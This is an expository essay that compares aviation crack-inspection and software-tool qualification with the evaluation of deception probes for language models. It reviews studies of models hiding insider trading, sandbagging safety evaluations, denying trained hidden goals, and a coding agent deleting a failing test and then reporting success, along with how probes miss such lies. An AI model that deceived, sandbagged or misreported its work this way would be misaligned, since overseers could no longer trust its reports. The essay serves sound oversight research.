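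The polygraph committee had no comparable way to create real spies to test. A student who takes part in a mock theft has a researcher's permission, loses little by failing the test, and knows exactly which act the questions are about. None of this is true of someone who has secretly betrayed their country for years. More mock-theft studies would have reduced the uncertainty about how well the polygraph detects mock thefts, but only a theory could have shown how those results apply to espionage.

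Model organisms raise the same doubt as mock crimes. A developer is better able to test its human reviewers, because it can slip transcripts of sabotage into their ordinary work, as Houston did with fingerprints, and count how many they catch.

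## Aviation: crack inspection and the qualification of software tools

Aviation engineers test inspectors much as fingerprint researchers test examiners. They plant cracks of known size in metal parts and count how many the inspectors find. Engineers also use software tools to write and check the programs that control an aircraft. How much they must know about a tool depends on what could happen if it failed.

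### Measuring how often inspectors find a crack

Airlines often look for cracks with fluorescent penetrant inspection. A worker coats the part with a dye that seeps into any crack open to the surface, washes off the excess, and applies a powder that draws the trapped dye back out. Under ultraviolet light, the crack appears as a glowing line. The physics is well understood, but airlines cannot work out from it how often a worker in a real workshop will notice a two-millimetre crack.

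The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook also known as MIL-HDBK-1823A, explains how to find out. Inspectors examine a set of specimens, some with cracks and some without, under ordinary working conditions. Engineers then fit a curve for the probability of detection (POD) of a crack of size *a*. When each result is simply a hit or a miss, a common choice is

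$$\mathrm{POD}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 a)}},$$

where β₀ and β₁ come from the data. If β₀ is −4 and β₁ is 4 per millimetre, inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of all 1.55 mm cracks. The second size is called *a*₉₀. Another set of specimens would give a slightly different curve, so engineers usually quote a somewhat larger size, *a*₉₀/₉₅, calculated so that it exceeds the true *a*₉₀ in 95% of such trials.

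According to the handbook, the aim is to determine the largest crack an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. A trial needs at least 60 cracked sites for hit-or-miss results, or 40 if the instrument also gives a signal strength. It also needs at least three times as many uncracked sites, to discourage guessing and estimate the false-positive rate. Engineers should pick the inspectors at random from everyone qualified, since the best inspector's results would be a poor guide to how the others perform.

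### Why 29 out of 29

Engineers can also run a simpler trial with cracks of a single size. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on damage to aircraft, describes this method alongside curve fitting. If inspectors find 90% of such cracks and each result is independent, the probability that they find all *n* cracks in a trial is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 cracks and 0.047 for 29. Inspectors who find fewer than 90% are even less likely to find all 29. Finding all 29 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. *Review of statistical methods used in quantifying NDT reliability* (2003), from the British engineering research organisation TWI, calls this a commonly adopted criterion for a reliable inspection.

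If the inspectors miss one crack, they need a longer trial. At a true detection rate of 90%, the probability of at most one miss in *n* cracks is

$$0.9^n+n(0.1)(0.9)^{n-1},$$

which first falls below 5% at *n* = 46, where it is 0.048. Engineers have to choose between the two trials in advance. If they planned to use 29 cracks and extended the trial to 46 only after a miss, inspectors with a true rate of 90% would pass about 7% of the time.

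Even an inspector who finds 95% of cracks will fail the 29-crack trial more than three times out of four, so a failed trial does not show that an inspection is bad. The hypothetical company's deception probe would not meet the criterion either, because it missed 10 of 100 known lies and a trial of that size allows at most four misses.

A 90% detection rate is modest by aviation's standards. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) target for commercial aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A single inspection can provide only about one of the nine factors of ten needed to reach that target. Engineers get the rest from other measures, such as better materials and conservative designs.

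Inspection schedules also depend on knowing how fast cracks grow. If a crack takes 3,000 flights to grow from a size that inspectors usually find to a size that breaks the part, an airline can inspect every 1,000 flights and have about three chances to catch it. The theory of metal failure behind that schedule can be far more detailed than anyone's understanding of how the inspector spots the crack. AI developers have no comparable theory of how quickly a hidden goal becomes dangerous, so they cannot schedule audits this way.

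### Making planted cracks resemble natural ones

Counting the planted cracks that inspectors find is useful only if natural cracks are about as easy to find. The Department of Defense handbook calls for fatigue cracks grown under conditions that represent service, because otherwise the trial may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". The specimens should match the real parts in shape, surface finish and, for most inspection methods, material. Internal stress also matters. Machining can smear metal over a crack and keep out the dye used to reveal it.

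Engineers may use spark-cut slots to check that an electronic probe passes over the whole part, but not to measure how well it detects real fatigue cracks. For dye inspections, fluorescent marks may be the best substitute for cracks when nobody has suitable specimens, though they may be too bright for a fair test. Inspectors must not become familiar with the specimens, because they could then find the cracks from memory.

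Engineers know how planted cracks must resemble real ones because they understand what affects each inspection method. They can also cut open a failed part and compare its cracks with the planted ones. The AI counterpart of a planted crack is a model organism, a model deliberately made misaligned. Developers who audit model organisms have few naturally misaligned models to compare them with.

A POD curve also needs a measure of size for its horizontal axis. The handbook says that size must be clearly defined and measurable, so that flaws with similar measurements produce similar readings, and it warns about shapeless targets such as corrosion. Deception is even harder to put on a scale. It can vary in the length of the lie or the importance of the hidden fact, and nobody knows which of these differences makes it easier to detect from a model's activations. Without such a scale, a developer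 can report a detection rate for a particular set of lies but has no curve for estimating the rate for others.

### The crack that inspectors missed before Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew steered with the other two engines and tried to land at Sioux City, Iowa, but 111 of the 296 people on board died in the crash, and another passenger died a month later.

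*Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the failure to a small region of titanium that had absorbed too much nitrogen while molten. The region was hard and brittle, and a crack grew from it over thousands of flights. United had inspected the disk with penetrant dye six times and recorded no cracks, though the crack was almost half an inch (12 mm) long at the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident.

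Two pieces of evidence support that length. A discoloured area on the broken surface measured 0.476 inches, and the engine maker's calculation of crack growth gave 0.498 inches for the date of the inspection. Investigators also found chemicals from the dye inside the crack and ruled out engine oil as their source because the oil contains a different phosphate. The dye had therefore entered the crack as it should, but the inspector either did not see it or did not recognise it.

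United suggested that shot peening, which strengthens a surface by blasting it with small beads, might have squeezed the crack shut. The NTSB rejected this because the dye had entered the crack and penetrant inspection had long worked on other peened parts. It could not tell exactly what had gone wrong, but it found several possible explanations in the workshop. The disk hung from a cable that ran through its central hole and hid part of the surface. To see that part, the inspector had to turn the heavy disk by jerking it upwards. Loose powder from the cable might have covered the crack. Inspectors also rarely found cracks in that part of the disk, so this inspector may have looked there only briefly.

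A POD curve based on crack size can easily leave out such failures. A cable can hide a long crack as well as a short one, but on the example curve above, inspectors would almost never miss a 12 mm crack, because the probability of detection approaches 1 as cracks get longer. Engineers could measure this risk in a trial without any new theory of dye, but only if the inspectors handled the disks throughout the trial as they did at work, including the cable.

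United's six inspections also gave less protection than they seemed to. If each had an independent 90% chance of finding the crack, all six would miss it only once in a million cases. The crack was too short at first for that calculation to apply, but according to the engine maker's analysis, it should normally have been detectable at several inspections before the last one. If every inspector used the same cable and expected no crack in the same place, the misses had shared causes. The Department of Defense handbook lists the idea that repeated inspections improve POD as a common misconception.

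Factory inspections had missed the original flaw for reasons engineers could explain. Ultrasound reflects well from a crack or a void, but poorly from hard titanium that blends into the metal around it. The manufacturer had also etched the disk with acid to reveal flaws, but before the final machining. The NTSB concluded that the machining or peening had probably opened a cavity at the flaw, and that etching the finished disk would have exposed it. An AI developer who audits a model before its last round of training could likewise miss a flaw that an audit of the finished model would find.

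This mattered more because the disk's approved life depended on the claim that it had no defects. The engine maker had calculated that a disk without defects would last at least 54,000 flights before a crack started, and the FAA divided this by three to set a limit of 18,000. That safety factor was generous for a disk without defects, but it did not protect against a defect that the inspections had missed.

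NTSB (2021) describes a later case, in which a fan blade broke on United Airlines Flight 1175. Thermal acoustic imaging, which vibrates a blade and detects the heat a crack gives off, had recorded a signal at the site of the crack in 2010 and 2015. An inspector explained the 2015 signal away, marking the record "paint". An interpretability researcher could just as easily dismiss a deception feature as a response to fiction, so a trial of an interpretability tool has to include the people who decide what its readings mean.

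### Tools that write or check flight software

Civil aviation's main standard for flight software is DO-178C, and a companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools used to develop that software. The FAA's *AC 20-115C* (2013) accepted both as one way to meet American airworthiness rules, and *AC 20-115D* (2017) brought the FAA's guidance closely into line with Europe's.

Developers must qualify a tool when it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools. FAS, a forum on aviation software standards, adds that a tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to show compliance with an objective. When a tool does need qualification, DO-178C requires confidence "at least equivalent" to what the replaced step would have given, as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

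The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how serious a failure of the flight software would be. TQL-1 is the strictest level.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and the developer skips other steps because of it | Tool could miss an error, but the developer skips no other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
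| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight code could insert an error, while a program that checks code for division by zero could only miss an error. The middle column covers a developer who trusts the division checker enough to drop some ordinary tests as well. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* explains that this case is treated separately because the developer is using the checker to justify skipping activities that were not its direct purpose.

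The same distinctions apply well to a deception probe. If a company uses the probe only as an extra alarm and does not mention it in its safety case, aviation's rules would not require the company to qualify the probe. If the company uses the lack of an alarm to justify skipping some behavioural tests, the probe belongs in the middle column. If the company trains the model to lower the probe's score, an error in the probe can change the model, so the probe would need TQL-1 for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

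But the lenient treatment of tools that can only miss errors assumes that other checks remain, so it would be a poor guide for a probe that provided the only evidence that a model has no hidden goal. A company relying on such a probe also could not meet the "at least equivalent" test in the usual way, because the probe would not replace an established step of known reliability.

### What engineers must know about a tool's internals

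At TQL-5, a developer states what the tool must do in the project and shows by testing that it does so under the intended conditions. Nobody has to examine the tool's source code, so a company can qualify a tool it bought from someone else. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) clarifies that DO-330 does not require a separate qualification plan at this level. On the five-grade scale, such evidence is measured performance, plus the known limits the developer has recorded.

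At TQL-1, by contrast, the tool's maker has to document its requirements, design and code, show how each follows from the one before, and test the code about as thoroughly as the most critical flight software. From TQL-1 to TQL-4, the maker must also consider the programs used to build the tool. FAS says these programs need qualification too if they replace a required step and nobody verifies their output.

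This knowledge is hard to place on the five-grade scale because it concerns how people designed the tool. An engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement it was written to meet, but a probe's weights come from an optimisation procedure. A developer could document the training program perfectly and still be unable to say why a particular weight is 0.3 instead of 0.2. An interpretability tool would therefore have great difficulty reaching TQL-1 by the ordinary route, however well it performed in tests.

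Software that proves mathematical properties of other software raises the question of theory more directly, since a proof provides no assurance if the reasoning behind the tool is unsound. Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt assessed such theoretical problems for three categories of these tools and simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated a way to avoid examining a complicated tool called a model checker. The model checker would produce a certificate containing its proof, and engineers would instead qualify a separate program that checks the certificate. This program can be far simpler than the model checker, just as checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one.

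The certificate lets others check a claim that something is absent. If a model checker reports that a program can never divide by zero, someone else can verify the steps behind that result. A probe's low deception score comes with no such steps, so a reviewer has to trust the probe or look for other evidence.

Another possibility is to run two dissimilar tools and compare their results. DO-330 mentions this as an alternative to ordinary qualification, but Pothon reports that a FAS working group had difficulty agreeing on a paper about it and withdrew the proposal.

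Standards outside aviation take a similar approach. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* explains that they all require a developer to determine how much confidence a tool needs and then provide evidence for it. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the developer assesses whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they would be to prevent or notice this. The result is one of three tool confidence levels (TCLs). A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, either because it can do no harm or because someone would very probably notice its mistakes. At TCL2 and TCL3, the developer can rely on past use, an assessment of how the tool's maker developed it, validation tests, or development under a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions, the standard favours the last two over past use. A deception probe would usually be at TCL3,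 since nobody would notice if it missed a lie.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, also allows "proven in use" arguments, in which a developer relies on a component's operating history. The history must cover the same version of the component under similar conditions and be complete enough that dangerous failures would appear in it. These arguments require little knowledge of a component's internals. A valve controller can build such a record because operators notice when a valve sticks. The lies a deception probe misses could go undiscovered for years, as mistaken fingerprint matches can, and each new model would change the conditions of use.

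### How much failure-free testing can show

The calculation behind the 29-crack trial also gives a general limit on evidence from testing. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore requires 2,995 failure-free trials, and showing that it is below one in a million requires about three million. The trials must also resemble real use, and any change to the system casts doubt on the old results.

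Aviation's targets are far beyond this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would still wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

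Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no useful information about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs a source other than the test. In one example, an observer who needs an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will run for the million hours.

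Past success with the same methods gives a developer only limited support for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, someone who began with no opinion should give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Ten successes out of ten give only 92%, and this assumes that the next project is like the others. By the same formula, ten safe AI models would be weak evidence that the eleventh is safe, even if developers could be sure about the first ten.

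Engineers have also tried to get very low failure rates by combining several programs that fail at different times. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently, then two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test this independence at such low rates. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work separately will tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Likewise, a trial large enough to measure each interpretability tool's error rate might be far too small to measure how often several tools fail together.

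Aviation kept using software despite these limits. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, relied on a demanding development process. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall their complaint that DO-178B required a very low failure probability and then accepted an insufficient method because nobody could prove that a system had achieved that probability. Some engineers they respect would abandon failure probabilities for software and concentrate on better practices. Others cite the impossibility of proof to defend the existing rules. Littlewood and Strigini still prefer probabilities, because these show when there is little reason for confidence. They also complain that the industry has collected little evidence of how well its recommended practices work.

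They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, and doubts have shifted towards the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result was right. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can run a model on millions of prompts. They can check whether a coding agent's report is false by rerunning its tests, but this doesn't establish whether the agent intended to deceive. The probe cannot serve as the oracle for that when the probe itself is being tested.

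## Probes that detect deception in language models

Researchers have built deception probes like the hypothetical company's. The best known come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues there trained several probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and published the results in 2025 as *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*.

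### How researchers train and apply the probe

The training data are pairs of nearly identical transcripts, which *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes as standard for deception probes. One transcript contains an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be dishonest. Researchers insert the same factual statement into both, as if the model had written it. They then discard the statement's last five tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which builds on the method. If the statement begins "The blue whale is the", the probe is trained only on activations from before the word "largest" or "smallest". It therefore can't learn to recognise false facts and has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

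For each remaining token *i*, researchers record the activations *aᵢ* at one layer. They choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* by logistic regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where *yᵢ* is 1 under the dishonest instruction and −1 under the honest one. The first term is small when dishonest tokens score well above zero and honest ones well below it. The second discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the training data. The resulting *w* is the probe's direction.

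To score a new response, researchers average *w·a + b* over its tokens. They also score about a thousand ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception and set the alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed.

### Detection rates and alarm levels

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on lies of a different kind from those in its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the tests, one in which the model hid insider trading and one in which it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Another test used role-played scenes in which a character had a reason to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.

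Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code (*Did you lie?*, 2026). The code set the alarm level from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, although the probe judges each response by its average score. This can matter when responses vary in length. Suppose 980 harmless responses have 200 tokens each and 20 more consist of a single high-scoring token. Those 20 are 2% of the responses but only about 0.01% of the tokens, so an alarm level that 99% of tokens stay below may still flag all 20. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports 86.7% for the same model and test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues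 had warned that small choices, such as which layer to read, could change the detection rate a great deal.

A probe can also rank responses very well and still miss most lies when the false-positive rate must be low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for deliberate falsehoods on transcripts of Gemini working as an agent. Its AUROC was 0.979, so it nearly always scored a deceptive transcript above an honest one. But it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The activations came from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so the probe measured how GLM represented the text and had no access to Gemini's own representations.

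Suppose that a company runs this probe on a million agent sessions a day, that it checks each session once, and that one session in 10,000 contains a deliberate falsehood. At the stricter alarm level, the base-rate formula used for the polygraph gives

$$\frac{0.01}{0.189}\times\frac{0.9999}{0.0001}\approx 529$$

honest sessions flagged for every deceptive one caught. The probe would catch 19 of the 100 deceptive sessions and flag about 10,000 honest ones. Reading each flagged session for three minutes would take 500 hours a day. At the looser level, the company would catch 57 deceptive sessions and flag about 20,000 honest ones, or 352 for each one caught.

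A safety case would rely on the sessions that raise no alarm. At the stricter level, the chance that such a session contains a falsehood is about 1 in 12,200, only slightly lower than the original 1 in 10,000. At the looser level, it is about 1 in 22,700. *AgentDecept* measured false positives per turn, so the false positive rate per session rises with the number of turns. An honest session of 20 turns, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has an 18% chance of raising at least one.

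### What the training pairs teach

The transcripts in a training pair differ only in the instruction, so the probe may learn something that correlates with the instruction instead of deception itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for such shortcuts. In one test, a user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The model answers either "(13)", which is true but ignores the requested format, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that detects lies should rate the first answer as more honest. Apollo's probe did so in only 17% of comparisons, and nearly all the others also did worse than chance.

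The training statements may explain this. They are true, so a model that is told to lie and then states one is disobeying. A probe could separate the training examples fairly well by detecting disobedience.

In a second test, models played people with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. Apollo's probe appeared to distinguish false answers from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.862, but the false answers all followed a persona prompt and the true ones an ordinary prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

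They then trained their own probe, adding questions for which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with honesty in the training data. The new probe scored 0.976 on the harder persona test. Its perfect scores on the shortcut tests are less impressive, since they had designed its training data to remove those shortcuts. They also expect to find more shortcuts. On one newer model, Gemma 4, a probe from another team scored almost perfectly on all three shortcut tests but only 0.171 on the harder persona test.

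### The shortage of agreed cases

Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, but others might call it acting. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such ambiguities are the main obstacle to progress. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo paper. The three are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They think researchers lack examples of it that can be labeled with confidence.

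Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than to reasoning about what others believe. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a view of what the opponent will believe. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model may be acting more like the dog than the poker player. They can test this by changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If a dog keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

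Role-play causes a second difficulty. The insider-trading test assigns the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha, with an elaborate background. If the model treats this as fiction, it may not be trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote the prompts in MASK, a similar collection of tests. It often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, sometimes a safety researcher, but rarely did so for prompts from real products.

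A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. Gemini normally says that it comes from Google, so a researcher might label its claim to be Qwen as a lie when it is closer to a sincere mistake.

People can usually guess what an animal wants, and so infer what it believes from its actions. This is harder with a language model, because nobody knows what it wants, if anything, and a chatbot does little except talk. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words. A coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed provides some evidence of what it knew.

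Researchers could also label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intent to deceive. But this would label as honest any deception that the reasoning does not mention. A probe that recognised only written scheming could get a perfect score, even though probes are mainly meant to catch what the text does not show. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might well work on strategic deception too, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does.

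### Wider tests and newer models

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, avoids the question of intent by testing for lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false. It covers models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's type of probe did little better than guessing in many of these settings.

The labels depend on comparing a model's answers in different contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the example of a user who states a harmful purpose before asking a multiple-choice question. The model counts as lying if its answer differs from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues had another model check one of these datasets, and it disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If all of those labels were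 wrong, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

Cooney and colleagues also doubted that many existing model organisms were lying. A model trained to deny a secret may only have learned to produce the denial. They therefore trained 13 new model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, from models that write out their reasoning. The models in one set had learned that the user was a woman. They reasoned that she needed feminine word endings when they translated a diary entry into French, but when she asked whether they knew her gender, they reasoned that they should deny it and did so. The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

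Apollo's method did much worse on these models than on lies told under instruction. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold for flagging a lie was in the wrong place. A developer could correct the threshold with enough labelled lies, but would have none when looking for an unknown hidden goal.

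Apollo's method did no better than guessing when the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, so training was not the only cause of its poor results. A different probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the instructed version but a median of 0.65 on the trained models. Training seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

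A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that are visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues consider this circular, because researchers must establish what a model organism believes before they can prove it is lying, and establishing that is itself a form of lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can already detect.

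Cooney and colleagues retrained the detectors for each of 31 open models and found that detection of instructed lies tended to improve with the model's capability. But Apollo's method scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and only 0.84 on its successor of the same size, Qwen 3.6 27B. A developer who assumed the first score would hold for the new model would have overestimated how well the method worked on it.

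Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI report the most encouraging results in *Telling FIBS* (2026). They trained larger probes, which read many tokens and several layers at once, on 163,016 transcripts. The lies in those transcripts contradict something earlier in the conversation, so anyone can check the labels by reading the transcript. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. The text alone doesn't show which of these models are lying. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the worst.

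Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a much simpler method did about as well as the probe. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. A developer who cited the probe as independent evidence would have to show that it catches lies that this question misses.

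The same probes also detected false answers from Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. These lies are useful test cases because nobody produced them for an experiment. But the researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and borderline answers would probably be harder to classify.

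Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the worst result does not really show a flaw in the probe. The model had learned to do badly at maths, and they think it was unaware of this when they asked. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. Without such a follow-up test, the explanation would be dangerous, because a developer could excuse any missed lie by saying that the model did not believe it was lying.

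Another of their models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%. When free users asked the same question, the probe flagged 2% of the model's denials. The model may not have had the goal of promoting the provider when talking to free users, in which case the probe was right not to flag those denials. But an auditor who signed in as a free user would have found nothing, and the absence claim would have been false for business customers.

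Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that detectors can add useful clues to a wider audit, for which a moderate signal is enough even if it tracks general misbehaviour. The stronger is that they can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping", which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach for current methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues had better results, but they also think probes are not ready for ambitious pre-release audits, because a probe may detect nothing while a model's scheming persona is inactive.

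### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind

Probes have a much better record at detecting what a user wants than at detecting deception by a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini's activations as it processes a prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

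People can check the labels by reading the text, as in the DeepMind team's earlier tests on harmful prompts. Cybersecurity experts labelled some requests as attacks and others as harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The team then chose the alarm threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy users.

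The simplest probe averaged its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of attacks in very long ones. Averaging can easily cause this. Suppose that each token in a 200-token attack scores 5 and each token of harmless code scores −1. On its own, the attack averages 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

$$-1+\frac{200\times 6}{900{,}000}\approx-0.999,$$

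which is almost the same as for harmless code.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but longer prompts then have more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. It still missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, though the estimates are imprecise. None of the methods is reliable against users who try to avoid detection.

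The team didn't need a theory of how Gemini represents cyberattacks to find the problem with long prompts. They took requests with known labels, surrounded them with code and counted the errors. The labels stayed correct because even a million tokens of surrounding code don't change whether a request asks for help with an attack.

Researchers can extend a misuse probe's track record with each new kind of input, but a deception probe needs new ground truth each time. If they put a question on which a model lies into a longer conversation or under a different prompt, the new context may change what the model believes, as it seems to have done when Gemini called itself Qwen. They would have to establish the model's belief again before they could count the result.

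### Grades of understanding

| Probe | Claim that its reading supports | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's misuse probes | This prompt asks for help with a cyberattack | Known limits |
| Apollo's deception probe | The model is lying under instruction, in situations like those tested | Known limits |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | This short answer contradicts what the model would normally say | Causal evidence |
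| FAR.AI's probes | The model has just stated something it believes to be false | Known limits, with some causal evidence |
| Any of these deception probes | The model is deceiving someone to achieve a goal of its own | None, for lack of agreed cases |

The causal evidence for FAR.AI's probes comes from comparing two models that both deny having a hidden goal, which only one of them has. The transcripts have the same structure, but the probe still distinguishes the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but the lying model was also trained to deny that goal, so the probe may be detecting the rehearsed denial instead of the belief behind it.

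Steering also cannot settle whether a probe detects deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that how well a direction detects deception can differ from how well it controls it, so a direction may reveal deception even if steering along it has no effect on the deception.

None of these probes is backed by an explanatory theory, and the simplest one, that models have a single internal signal for deception, looks wrong. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to find a direction that encodes deception, deleted that direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. If there were only one signal, the second probe should have found nothing. By repeating the process, they found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some models with 7 and 14 billion. Some of these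 may reflect side effects of deceptive text, such as its tone. But if different kinds of lie use different directions, there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained on one kind to detect the others.

Deception may not correspond to a fixed set of directions that a probe could find. Smith and colleagues compare it with a discovered attack in chess, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. A chess program may play this move often because its search through possible moves keeps arriving at it. An opponent could recognise the pattern on the board even if no component inside the program stands for "discovered attack".

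## Natural language autoencoders

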